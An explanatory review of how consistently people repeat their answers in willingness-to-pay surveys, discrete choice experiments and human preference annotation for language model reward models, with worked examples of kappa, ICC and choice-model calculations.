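# Test-retest reliability of stated preferences and of repeated human judgments of model outputs

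## What does it mean for an answer about preferences to be reliable?

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which people give the same answer when asked the same question on two occasions. Social scientists use it to check many kinds of measurement. It matters for preferences because two fields treat people's answers as measurements of what they want. Economists survey people to estimate how much they value goods without a market price, such as clean rivers. AI developers pay people to compare the outputs of language models, then train models on those comparisons.

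Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, measured how often answers changed in a Swiss survey about removing traces of medicines, cosmetics and pesticides from waste water. They showed 1,000 people six cards each. One card offered a choice between a nationwide programme for 100 francs a year on the household's water bill, a programme in the respondent's own canton for 50 francs, and no change at no cost. The researchers sent the same cards to the same people six months and two years later. Among the 131 who answered all three times, 63% of the choices after six months matched the original ones, and 59% did after two years.

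People who judge language model outputs also change their answers, and over much shorter gaps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they know about a user, participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

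### How the two fields collect and use answers

Economists call a preference that they infer from what people say in a survey, rather than from what people buy, a stated preference. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get a good or a change. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define it with an equation:

$$v(P, Q_0, y) = v(P, Q_1, y - WTP)$$

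Here $v$ is the well-being a person can reach with income $y$ at prices $P$, and the environment improves from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$. Someone who pays exactly their WTP for the improvement is as well off as before. Nobody can observe that point of indifference, so researchers have to rely on a survey answer instead.

Surveys get the answer in two main ways, which Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, distinguish by how the survey describes the good. Contingent valuation presents the change as a whole and asks for the most a respondent would pay, or for a yes or no at a stated price. A discrete choice experiment breaks the options into attributes and has people choose among different combinations, usually over a series of tasks. The Swiss cards were a discrete choice experiment, but the same survey also included a contingent valuation question,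 which asked how much a respondent would pay at most to bring the risk down to its lowest level nationwide. Researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated-preference studies by 2011, and governments use the results in policy analysis and in claims for environmental damage.

Preference annotation is the counterpart in AI. An annotator reads a user's request and two responses from a language model and marks the better one, sometimes with a grade such as "slightly" or "much" better. A reward model learns from many such labels to give any single response a score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, or use the scores to choose among responses. Most reward models learn their scores through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

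$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

With equal scores, A wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 3, a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

Economists use nearly the same formula. Brouwer and colleagues, like most of their field, assume that an option's worth to a person is a systematic part $V$, which depends on its attributes and price, plus a random part. Under the usual assumption about the random part, a person choosing between A and B picks A with probability $\sigma(V_A - V_B)$.

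Both models therefore allow a person to answer differently next time. But most training pipelines fit the formula to one label per pair, so they provide no direct way to check how often that happens. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the widely used datasets. A score gap that a model learns from single labels mixes inconsistency in each person's answers with disagreement between people.

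### Four things that are easy to confuse

The word "reliable" can conflate four things: whether a person gives the same answer each time, whether different people agree, whether a group's average stays stable, and whether the answer measures what it should (validity).

Intra-annotator agreement is a person's agreement with themselves, and measuring it requires the same person to answer the same question twice. Researchers nearly always report inter-annotator agreement, which is agreement between people and requires only two people who each answer once. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement.

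Annotators can be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet different annotators' ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.47. The annotators seem to have had steady but different standards, although one point is a large change on a five-point scale.

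Abercrombie and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They had 16 crowdworkers label texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The workers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and labeled them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and another worker's label 66.7% of the time. If the two rounds were independent, only the 7.5-point difference has to be explained by lasting differences between workers, because the rest of their disagreement with each other is no larger than their disagreement with themselves.

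Without repeat labels, nobody can compare how often people agree with each other to how often they agree with themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs. That may be right, but the same 71.4% could also come from experts with firm and conflicting tastes, or from experts who would each give a different label next week.

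A group average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. Loomis (1989), in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Contingent Valuation Method*, surveyed the same people twice, nine months apart, and found no significant difference between their first and second willingness to pay. Among households from the general population, however, the two answers correlated at only 0.42, so a person's first answer accounted for about 18% of the variation in the second. In the Swiss data, the share of people choosing each option also barely changed between surveys, although about four in ten individual choices did.

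Some evidence of stability comes from asking different people at different times. In *Temporal Reliability of Estimates from Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) took up a US government panel's advice to average WTP answers over time. They compared two independent samples, interviewed more than two years apart, on a programme to protect an Alaskan sound from oil spills, and found the same split for and against in both. This stability is useful for a cost-benefit analysis, which needs the group figure. But comparing separate samples doesn't show whether an individual's answers hold up, which a reward model needs if it is supposed to learn one user's tastes.

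A reliable answer may still not be valid. Bishop and Boyle compare a researcher to an archer. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is whether they cluster around the bull's eye, so an archer can be very consistent and miss every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator may give the same labels week after week and do well in any retest, but if the developers also had emotional support in mind, the labels measure the wrong thing.

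People can answer a question about their preferences consistently and still misstate what they would do. Johnston and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment that compared hypothetical and real cash offers for goose-hunting permits. The hunters' stated willingness to sell exceeded their actual willingness to sell by about 60%. Asking the hypothetical question again would not have revealed this gap, since every hunter could have given the same answer twice. The researchers found it by comparing the answers with real sales, but annotation projects usually have nothing equivalent to compare with.

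### Percentage agreement, kappa and ICC

Percentage agreement is the share of items that get the same label both times. It is easy to understand, but it can flatter annotators when one label dominates, because two people who almost always say "acceptable" will match most of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives Cohen's version:

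$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For a retest, $P_e$ is each label's relative frequency on the first occasion times its relative frequency on the second, summed over all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

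Take an annotator who labels 100 pairs twice and gives 80 of them the same label. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Both labels equally common | Label A used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 40 | 80 |
| B both times | 40 | 0 |
| A, then B | 10 | 10 |
| B, then A | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

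With equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. With the lopsided labels, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Kappa is negative here because the annotator chose B ten times on each occasion, but never for the same pair.

Real data can show high agreement with a kappa near zero. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a remembered preference should guide a model's answer, checked whether the requests in 400 situations were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same situation, which gives 97.75% agreement and a kappa of about −0.01. In *I play of the cello* (2026), an evaluation of multilingual models, one set of sentences had high agreement but a kappa of exactly 0 because the preferred sentence was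 always placed on the same side. Both sets had too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could recognise one, so neither kappa proves that they were careless. A study should therefore report how common each label was alongside agreement and kappa.

When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5. The experts' 71.4% agreement in the study of research reports becomes (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43, which matches the published 0.428 for a version of kappa that handles several annotators. Likewise, the 68% self-agreement in the memory study would be a kappa of 0.36 if each side won equally often and nobody switched to a tie on the second visit.

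Percentage agreement and ordinary kappa are poor tools for amounts of money or scores out of 100. They treat a respondent who says 50 francs and later 55 just like one who goes from 50 to 500. For numerical answers, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people or items:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lasting}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{lasting}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

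Suppose people's lasting values for a clean river have a standard deviation of 40 francs, and each person's answers vary around their own lasting value with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 1,600 and 400, so the ICC is 0.80. In a group whose lasting values have a standard deviation of only 20, the same variation in each person's answers gives an ICC of 0.50. A simple correlation between two rounds of answers also depends on how much people's values differ. Loomis found a correlation of 0.78 among visitors and 0.42 among general households, but this may be only because the visitors' values differed more from one another, not because their answers were more consistent.

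James also lists six versions of the ICC. Some count it as disagreement if every respondent's answer is ten francs higher the second time, while others ignore such a shared shift, as an ordinary correlation does. If a study doesn't say which version it used, readers can't tell whether its ICC counts such shifts as disagreement.

### Three explanations of a changed answer

None of these measures shows why an answer changed. Memory of the first answer and real changes in circumstances can both spoil a retest, but even without them, an annotator who picks response A on Monday and response B on Thursday could have done so for more than one reason.

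The annotator may have preferred A all along and misreported it on Thursday because of random error, such as a slip of the mouse or a hasty reading.

The annotator may also be indifferent between the two responses, in which case either label is as good as the other. A form that forces a choice will hide this. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", and did so in 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept.

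Or the annotator may have had no ranking of A and B before being asked, and formed one each time from whatever came to mind, perhaps A's clarity on Monday and B's warmth on Thursday. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

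## How stable are stated amounts of money over months and years?

Over months or years, people may also change their answers because their circumstances or the good being valued changed. A household that has lost an income, for example, has good reason to offer less for a clean river. *Temporal Reliability of Willingness to Pay from the National Survey of Fishing* (Whitehead and Aiken, 2003) therefore calls a contingent valuation survey reliable over time if willingness to pay stays stable while the factors that affect it stay the same. Among these factors, *Environmental value and valuation over time* (Scheufele and Bennett, 2008) discusses income, the price and availability of substitutes, how scarce the good has become, and how much people have learned about it.

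Some researchers test stability by going back to the same people. Others give the same survey to a new sample.

### The same people, asked again

In the nine-month retest that found no significant change in average WTP, Loomis also used a Chow test to check whether the same equation predicted WTP in both rounds. The test found no significant difference at the 1% level. This is a lenient standard for claiming stability, because only strong evidence of a change would have counted as a difference.

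Kealy and co-authors also drew favourable conclusions about stability from retests published in 1988 and 1990. *Testing the Limits of Temporal Stability* (Neher, Duffield and colleagues, 2017) cites two retests of yes-or-no questions at a stated price, one after nine months and the other after three years. Neither found a significant change in average willingness to pay. The correlations between each person's first and second answers varied more from study to study.

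Jorgensen's *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (2023) puts most correlations from methodologically sound retests between 0.50 and 0.70. Several later health studies reported correlations of 0.51 to 0.94 for goods such as a vaccine or avoiding an illness, but they had only 47 to 97 respondents each. With 47 respondents, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.76, so retests of this size estimate reliability only roughly.

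The question format also affects how much change a retest can detect. An open-ended question records an amount, so a change from 40 to 200 francs is visible. If the survey asks for a yes or no at 30 francs, the same person says yes both times and looks consistent, while someone whose WTP slips from 31 to 29 francs changes their answer. Agreement between repeated yes-or-no answers therefore depends heavily on which prices the researchers chose, and the agreement rate is not directly comparable with a correlation between amounts.

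A shorter interval leaves less time for real change. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), researchers interviewed a random sample of the population face to face three times in five weeks and asked each time what they would pay for a hypothetical health intervention. They judged the reliability "acceptable but not substantial", using the ICC and a generalizability analysis, which divides the variation in answers among several sources. Differences between participants were the largest source, but the interaction between participants and time was also substantial, meaning that some people's answers changed differently from other people's.

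The average also shifted significantly between the first and second interviews. A whole sample's income or health is unlikely to change much in five weeks, so the interviews themselves more likely caused the shift. People may have thought about the question in between, or had a better idea of what the interviewer wanted.

Four participants with very high valuations also strongly affected the results. This can happen whenever people state amounts of money. Suppose 96 of 100 people do not differ in any lasting way, and their answers vary at random around 50 francs with a standard deviation of 20. The other four say 500 francs both times. The ICC for the whole group is about 0.95, although for the 96 the first answer does not help predict the second. If the other four had said 500 francs once and 50 the next time, they would have lowered the ICC. A retest of WTP should report its result with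 and without the highest bidders, or use a measure based on ranks.

### Why the average can stay still while people move

Suppose each answer is the person's lasting value plus a deviation that is specific to the occasion:

$$w_{it} = m_i + e_{it}$$

Here $w_{it}$ is the amount person $i$ states on occasion $t$, $m_i$ is the person's lasting value, and $e_{it}$ is the deviation from it. If the deviations are independent and average zero, averaging over many people mostly cancels them.

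In a hypothetical sample of 400 respondents, lasting values have a standard deviation of 40 francs, and each survey's answers deviate from those values with a standard deviation of 40 francs as well. The ICC is then 0.50, at the lower end of Jorgensen's range. Between two surveys, the change in one person's answer has a standard deviation of √2 × 40, or about 57 francs, and the change in the average has a standard deviation of 57/√400, or about 2.8 francs. If the deviations are normally distributed, half the respondents would change their answers by more than 38 francs, but the average would usually move by less than 6 francs.

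Noise can even help a survey pass a test of stable averages. A paired t-test, which Loomis used, compares the average change with the variation in individual changes. With 100 respondents and the figures above, the average would have to move by about 11 francs for the change to be significant at the 5% level. If individual changes varied half as much, 5.5 francs would be enough. So when individual answers are erratic, "no significant change" is weak evidence of stability unless the researchers also report how large a change they could have detected.

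A stable average doesn't show that the changes in individuals' stated amounts were errors. Over nine months, some households gain income and others lose it, and some people grow fonder of a lake while others stop visiting. These real changes can cancel out in an average, just as misreports do.

The average can also change while the correlation between the two sets of answers stays perfect, because a correlation ignores a shift that everyone shares. Jorgensen accepts such answers as perfectly reliable because people have kept their places relative to one another. But if everyone offered ten francs more the second time, an agency that multiplies the average by two million households would raise its estimate of the benefit by 20 million francs.

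### New samples, years later

Researchers can also survey a new sample at the later date, which avoids the problem of people remembering their first answers and works when the original respondents are out of reach. Whitehead and Aiken list several early US studies that did this with gaps of a few months to two years, including one by Reiling and co-authors in 1990, and these found evidence of reliability. The oil-spill survey by Carson and colleagues also used new samples. Its results were steady at each price and showed no sign of the "clear and substantial time trend" that the government panel had warned would cast doubt on the method.

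Results over longer gaps depend more on what the researchers adjust for. Whitehead and Hoban (1999) found that willingness to pay had changed significantly over five years, but not after they controlled for factors that affect demand. If the factor is income, this is good evidence that the survey is reliable. The evidence is weaker if the factor is attitudes, because the same respondents report them in the same interview. Stated attitudes and willingness to pay could then shift together, and controlling for one could account for the change in the other even if neither measure is reliable.

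Neher and colleagues extended the gap to thirty years, more than three times the longest they found in earlier work. In a 1985 survey, researchers asked people who had boated through the Grand Canyon on private trips whether they would have paid a stated amount more than the trip had cost them, under each of four hypothetical river flows. Neher and colleagues asked people who made the trip in 2014 and 2015 the same questions. Retesting the same people was impractical because for most boaters this is a once-in-a-lifetime trip of about 18 days. The samples were 171 people in 1985 and 404 in 2015.

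The table gives average WTP per trip in 2015 dollars. The last column gives the smallest difference that would have been significant at the 5% level, calculated from the standard errors that Neher and colleagues report.

| River flow (cubic feet per second) | 1985 | 2015 | Difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $518 | $628 | $110 | $198 |
| 13,000 | $1,144 | $1,227 | $83 | $252 |
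| 22,000 | $1,168 | $1,382 | $214 | $261 |
| 40,000 | $973 | $1,094 | $121 | $277 |

The boaters valued the four flows in the same order both times, and none of the differences is significant. Neher and colleagues conclude that carefully designed surveys can give stable estimates over several decades. The table supports this, but only within wide margins. WTP was higher in 2015 at every flow, and an increase would have had to reach between 22% and 38% to count as significant. (The same people valued all four flows, so the four increases are not independent evidence.)

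Although the averages are close, the distribution of WTP probably changed between the two surveys. Neher and colleagues analysed both surveys together and found that price affected answers less in 2015. People were less likely than in 1985 to say yes at low prices and more likely to say yes at high ones. In their model, this makes the spread of WTP over a third wider.

Such wide margins are common with yes-or-no questions, because each answer shows only whether the respondent's WTP is above or below one price. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) address this problem under the name "reliability" in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, which reanalyses 120 data sets from 51 articles in which respondents faced a single price. They call an estimate reliable if it is precise and changes little with the statistical method. For example, when they constructed textbook data with 100 answers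 at each of ten prices, six methods all gave WTP estimates between $18 and $21.

In 22% of comparisons between prices in real data, the share of people saying yes did not fall as the price rose, and some methods gave average estimates more than three times as high as a deliberately conservative method. The meta-analysis doesn't measure test-retest reliability, because it doesn't compare anyone's first answer with a second. But it does show that two surveys can seem to agree over time partly because neither estimate is very precise.

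### When the question changes

Whitehead and Aiken found a large drop in willingness to pay between two US government surveys on fishing, hunting and wildlife watching. In 1991 and 1996, interviewers asked different samples of people whether they would still have taken any trips if their costs for the year had been higher by a stated amount. Among bass anglers, 51% said yes in 1991 and 39% in 1996, though the average increase they were asked about was similar after adjusting for inflation. Each activity had between 965 and 4,851 respondents in each year.

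Whitehead and Aiken report that willingness to pay (WTP) fell by 38% for bass fishing, 61% for trout fishing, 22% for deer hunting and 54% for wildlife watching. They took these figures directly from a model of the logarithm of WTP, a shortcut that overstates large falls. Converted exactly, the falls are 32%, 46%, 20% and 42%, in the same order, which are still substantial.

Bass anglers spent 191 million days fishing in 1996, up from 158 million in 1991, which suggests that Americans had not come to value these activities less. Differences in income didn't explain the fall in stated value either, although the income data were flawed. Average income among bass anglers appeared to drop from $42,000 to $32,000 after inflation, which Whitehead and Aiken attribute to a change in the income question.

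They suspect that a change in the valuation question had a similar effect. The 1991 version asked about trips anywhere, while the 1996 version asked about trips in the respondent's home state. An angler who would react to higher costs by fishing in a neighboring state could say yes to the first version and no to the second. The surveys also used different sets of prices, which can affect estimates on its own.

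If the wording explains the drop, the comparison isn't a retest, because the two surveys measured the value of different things. The drop then wouldn't show that respondents were inconsistent, but it would still be a problem for anyone who reuses old estimates. A few added words may have changed the apparent value of a fishing season by a third, and a reader who saw only the two averages would mistake this for a change in preferences.

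### Recessions, a pandemic and smog

A stable WTP could be a bad sign if circumstances have changed a great deal. Neher and colleagues say the stability they found counts in their survey's favour only because the canyon trip had changed so little. Boaters in both surveys ranked the same five features of the trip highest, out of 24, in the same order.

*How Sensitive Are Environmental Valuations To Economic Downturns?* (Loureiro and Loomis, 2017) compares a 2006 survey about the Prestige oil spill with a second wave from 2009, when Spain was in a serious recession. Median willingness to pay was €60.36 in 2006 and lower in 2009. Loureiro and Loomis attribute the fall to the economy and not to an unreliable survey. This is plausible, because willingness to pay depends on income by definition, and a survey whose results stayed the same in a deep recession would be suspect.

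Lost income during a recession can explain only a limited fall in WTP. Jacobsen and Hanley found in a 2009 meta-analysis that WTP for biodiversity rises less than proportionally with income. If the same holds for oil spills, a 10% loss of income should lower WTP by less than 10%. A much larger fall would need a further explanation, such as fear of losing a job. The best evidence would come from asking the same people again and checking whether WTP fell most in the households whose finances had worsened.

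Comparisons of WTP before and during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as the one Hynes, Armstrong and colleagues published in 2021, are harder to interpret because the pandemic changed several things at once. It cut some people's incomes, closed many of the places where they would otherwise have spent money, and may have made parks and coasts more valuable to them. These effects can offset each other, so even an unchanged average could hide large changes. Judging whether the answers are reliable therefore requires evidence on each effect.

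He and Zhang (2021), in *Current Air Pollution and Willingness to Pay for Better Air Quality*, ran contingent valuation surveys in Nanjing over a year. They found that stated willingness to pay (WTP) for future improvements in air quality rose by 0.693% for every 1% rise in the current level of PM2.5, the fine particles in smog. If this relationship holds for large changes, a doubling of pollution would raise stated WTP by about 62%.

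People who state a higher amount for cleaner air after a smoggy week may not be making a mistake. Someone new to the city may reasonably take that week as evidence of how bad the air will be in future. A person who has lived there for twenty years learns little from one more smoggy week, so if their answer rises just as much, it probably reflects what is on their mind during the survey. The survey asks about cleaner air in the future, and its value to that person shouldn't depend much on the week of the interview. Comparing newcomers with long-term residents would help separate these two explanations.

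Scheufele and Bennett note that people may value a coastline very highly just after an oil spill, then revise their answers as they learn more about the spill's causes and consequences. This complicates compensation claims, because both answers may be sincere and a court has to decide which date's answer to use.

### Averages for policy, individual answers for predicting people

A government may use average WTP in a cost-benefit analysis long after the survey. Metcalfe and Baker (2012), in *The sensitivity of willingness to pay to an economic downturn*, point out that the gap can be several months or even years, and that using the older figure is justified only if values are stable. Because the analysis uses an average, individual correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 are tolerable if the deviations cancel out and the sample is large enough.

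Jorgensen objects to judging reliability by averages at all, because the answers come from individuals and a steady average doesn't show how much random error each answer contains. The objection matters to some extent even for policy work, because economists check whether a survey is valid by testing, for example, whether WTP rises with income, and random error makes such relationships harder to detect. If lasting WTP has a correlation of 0.40 with income and the answers have a reliability of 0.50, the correlation in the data will be only 0.40 × √0.50, or about 0.28. A researcher with a small sample could miss it and wrongly conclude that the survey was invalid.

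Individual correlations matter more for learning one person's preferences. Loomis's correlations of 0.42 for general households and 0.78 for visitors show that one answer can reveal little. If the answers were equally spread out in both rounds, a general household that first offered $100 more than average would be expected to offer only $42 more than average nine months later, and a visitor $78 more. Under the same assumption, using a household's first answer to predict its second reduces the typical error by only about 9% compared with guessing the average for everyone, and by about 37% for visitors.

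## How often do people make the same choice when a task is repeated?

Discrete choice experiments ask people to pick from a few options, which is closer to what annotators of language models do than naming an amount of money in answer to an open-ended question. Consistency is also easy to check, because researchers can show someone the same options twice and see whether they make the same choice.

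### Repeats within one survey

The quickest way to check consistency is to repeat a task within the same survey, usually several tasks later, and leave the repeat out of the analysis. In *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* (2021), for example, participants answered twelve tasks plus a repeat of the fourth.

Brouwer and colleagues ran this check on 250 of their Swiss respondents. They repeated the first card as the fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh without telling the respondents, and 80% chose the same option. The rate was 82% when the repeat came fourth and 75% when it came seventh, but with only about 60 people at each position, this difference could easily be due to chance.

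Among the people who answered all three Swiss surveys, 66% made the same choice on that first card after six months and 64% after two years. So about 20% of answers changed within minutes and 34% within six months. The two groups aren't identical, but more than half of the inconsistency at six months seems to have been there before anyone's circumstances could have changed.

Moving the options around on the screen seems to have little effect on how often people repeat their choices. In *Testing the consistency of preferences in discrete choice experiments* (Segovia and Palma, 2021), 101 people in Texas made the same twelve choices three times in a session of about half an hour. Each screen offered three artichoke products and the option of buying nothing. In the second round the options changed places, and 69% of choices matched the first round. In the third round the options returned to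 their original places but the tasks came in a new order, and 67% matched. If position had caused most of the changes, putting the options back should have raised the share of matching choices.

The researchers called the choices inconsistent and the 67% worrying in their 2017 working paper, but called the choices consistent in the published article. Both descriptions are defensible. Random answers would match about 25% of the time with four equally popular options, so the participants were far from guessing. But they also changed a third of their answers within half an hour.

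Other surveys have found similar or lower rates. In a pilot for *Incentivizing Rural Work Preferences Among Specialist Physicians* (2024), 30 of 42 participants (71%) repeated their choice. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* (2023), where participants chose between two services and an opt-out, only 57.9% did. Few opted out, so chance agreement was at least 45%, and kappa was at most about 0.24.

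*Experience and rationality under risk* (2020) used a deliberately hard test, in which participants repeated a choice between two options that their earlier answers had shown to be almost equally attractive to them. They chose the same option 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Should researchers exclude people who fail a repeat?

Some researchers repeat a task to screen out careless respondents. Another common screen is a dominant task, in which one option is better on every attribute. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019) compared six kinds of check across many data sets and found that respondents failed the repeat test most often.

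Even careful people sometimes answer differently when a task is repeated. In the economists' choice model, a person may have an 80% chance of choosing A over B each time. If the two choices are independent, this person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Giving different answers about a third of the time is therefore consistent with the model.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents are attentive and repeat a three-option choice 80% of the time, while the other 100 click at random. Excluding everyone whose answer changes on a single repeated task would remove 180 attentive people and 67 random clickers, and keep 33 random clickers. It would also keep anyone who ticks the first option on every card, as long as the options stay in the same places.

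Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested repeated and dominant tasks as screens for bad respondents in four new data collections. Sensitivity (the share of bad respondents who fail the test) and specificity (the share of good respondents who pass it) both varied with the kind of bad answering, the number of options per task and the number of test tasks. The researchers concluded that these tasks are unreliable screens and reduce statistical power by taking the place of ordinary tasks.

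A measure called root likelihood did better in all but one scenario. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted model assigns to the options a person actually chose:

$$RLH = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability of the person's choice in task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. Someone who clicks at random among three options tends to score around one third, and someone with steady tastes will score higher. The measure uses every answer and needs no extra tasks. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Jonker and colleagues also used a choice model to define the benchmark for good answers.

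Giving a different answer when a task is repeated is therefore weak grounds for excluding a respondent. Exclusion also disproportionately removes people who find the options nearly equal, which makes the remaining sample look more decisive than the population. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* (MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no standard for how many failures make a respondent's data unacceptable. It recommends treating a failure as an unexpected response to look into. A sensible first step is to estimate the results with and without the people who failed.

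### Retests after weeks, months and years

Until 2012, the studies that gave people the same choice tasks on separate occasions came from health economics. *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012) summarises three of them, all with two options per task. Students choosing between treatments for knee injuries made the same choice 86% of the time after two weeks. In a study of social care, 47 older people made the same choice 82% of the time after 11 to 60 days. Arthritis patients who answered three times over four months matched their earlier choices 76% of the time in the second interview and 87% in the third. If the two options were equally popular, the 82% agreement in the social care study corresponds to a kappa of 0.64.

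Liebe and colleagues then ran their own retest on wind power in central Germany. They phoned 172 people twice, eleven months apart, and asked them to choose among three programmes on each of five cards. Programme A cost nothing. Programmes B and C restricted wind farms, for example by keeping turbines further from homes, and raised the monthly power bill by up to €6. Respondents made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with about 34% expected by chance.

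Of the 355 choices that changed, 141 were swaps between the two paid programmes. These swaps may have mattered little to the respondents, who may have valued the two programmes about equally. By Liebe and colleagues' own counts, the other 214 changes, or 25% of all 860 choices, were between the free programme and a paid one, so they go too far when they write that people rarely changed their minds about whether to pay at all.

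Some people were also much more consistent than others. Among respondents, 20% made the same choice on all five cards and 6% on none. If everyone had repeated each choice with a probability of 59%, those figures would have been about 7% and 1%. The overall rate of 59% therefore describes few respondents well.

In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) used real purchases, whereas respondents in the surveys above never had to pay for what they chose. They gave 25 people in Copenhagen a 45-kroner voucher each and had them choose among three bags of apples in each of twelve tasks. A random draw then selected one task, and participants received the apples they had chosen in it, along with any change from the voucher. They repeated the whole experiment two weeks later, and 78.7% of their choices were the same.

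People chose among three options but seldom picked the cheap standard bag, so Mørkbak and Olsen put chance agreement at 45% rather than one third. This gives a kappa of 0.62. Memory probably played a limited part, since 68% of the participants couldn't say whether they had changed any answers. It is unclear whether the money made people more consistent, because no comparison group made hypothetical choices and apples are also more familiar than wind-power programmes.

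If repetition helps people work out what they want, their choices should be more consistent in a second retest than in the first. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2017), in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, tested this with visitors to a New Zealand peninsula whose beaches are eroding. Respondents ranked six options on a card, from doing nothing to building a sea wall, with different effects on local taxes. They ranked the same options again three and six months later.

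An option kept its rank 29% of the time between the first and second surveys, 26% between the first and third, and 28% between the second and third, so agreement did not improve with repetition. Random ranking would give 17%. Matching all six ranks is a strict test, and respondents were more consistent about their top choice, with 42% ranking the same option first in both the first and second surveys.

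The table corrects these rates for chance. The correction treats the two paid options as equally popular for the Swiss figures, and all options as equally popular for the artichoke and coastal figures. If some of these options were more popular than others, the true kappas are lower.

| Study | Gap | Options | Same choice | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer and colleagues | Minutes | 3 | 80% | 41% | 0.65 |
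| Segovia and Palma | Minutes | 4 | 69% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Mørkbak and Olsen | 2 weeks | 3 | 79% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Matthews and colleagues, first place only | 3 months | 6 | 42% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Brouwer and colleagues | 6 months | 3 | 63% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Liebe and colleagues | 11 months | 3 | 59% | 34% | 0.38 |
| Brouwer and colleagues | 2 years | 3 | 59% | 41% | 0.30 |

Kappa is around 0.6 when the task is repeated within two weeks and between 0.3 and 0.4 when it is repeated after three months or more. The longer gap may not be the only reason for the drop, because the studies with short gaps mostly asked about food and those with long gaps about the environment. But the Swiss survey shows the same drop with a single topic.

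### Why choices, coefficients and WTP can disagree

Researchers assess test-retest reliability by counting identical choices, comparing the coefficients of choice models fitted to each survey, and comparing the willingness to pay (WTP) that those coefficients imply. Responses can be reliable by one of these measures but not by another.

Requiring identical choices is the strictest test of reliability. Suppose a person's tastes never change, and they choose among three options with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. If the random part of each choice is independent, they make the same choice twice only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. The estimated coefficients may still be the same in both surveys, because individual switches can cancel out.

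A choice model can only estimate the strength of each taste relative to the size of the random part of people's choices. If people answer more carefully the second time, all the coefficients grow in proportion even though tastes have not changed. Researchers therefore test whether the coefficients still differ after allowing for a change in the variance of the random part, called the error variance.

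WTP avoids this problem because it is a ratio:

$$WTP = -\frac{\beta_{\text{attribute}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

A change in error variance multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio. But the ratio can also amplify small changes in the coefficients. In the German study, the coefficient for moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away from homes fell from 0.416 to 0.222, while the price coefficient went from −0.223 to −0.251. Together they roughly halved the estimated WTP, from €1.90 to €0.93 a month.

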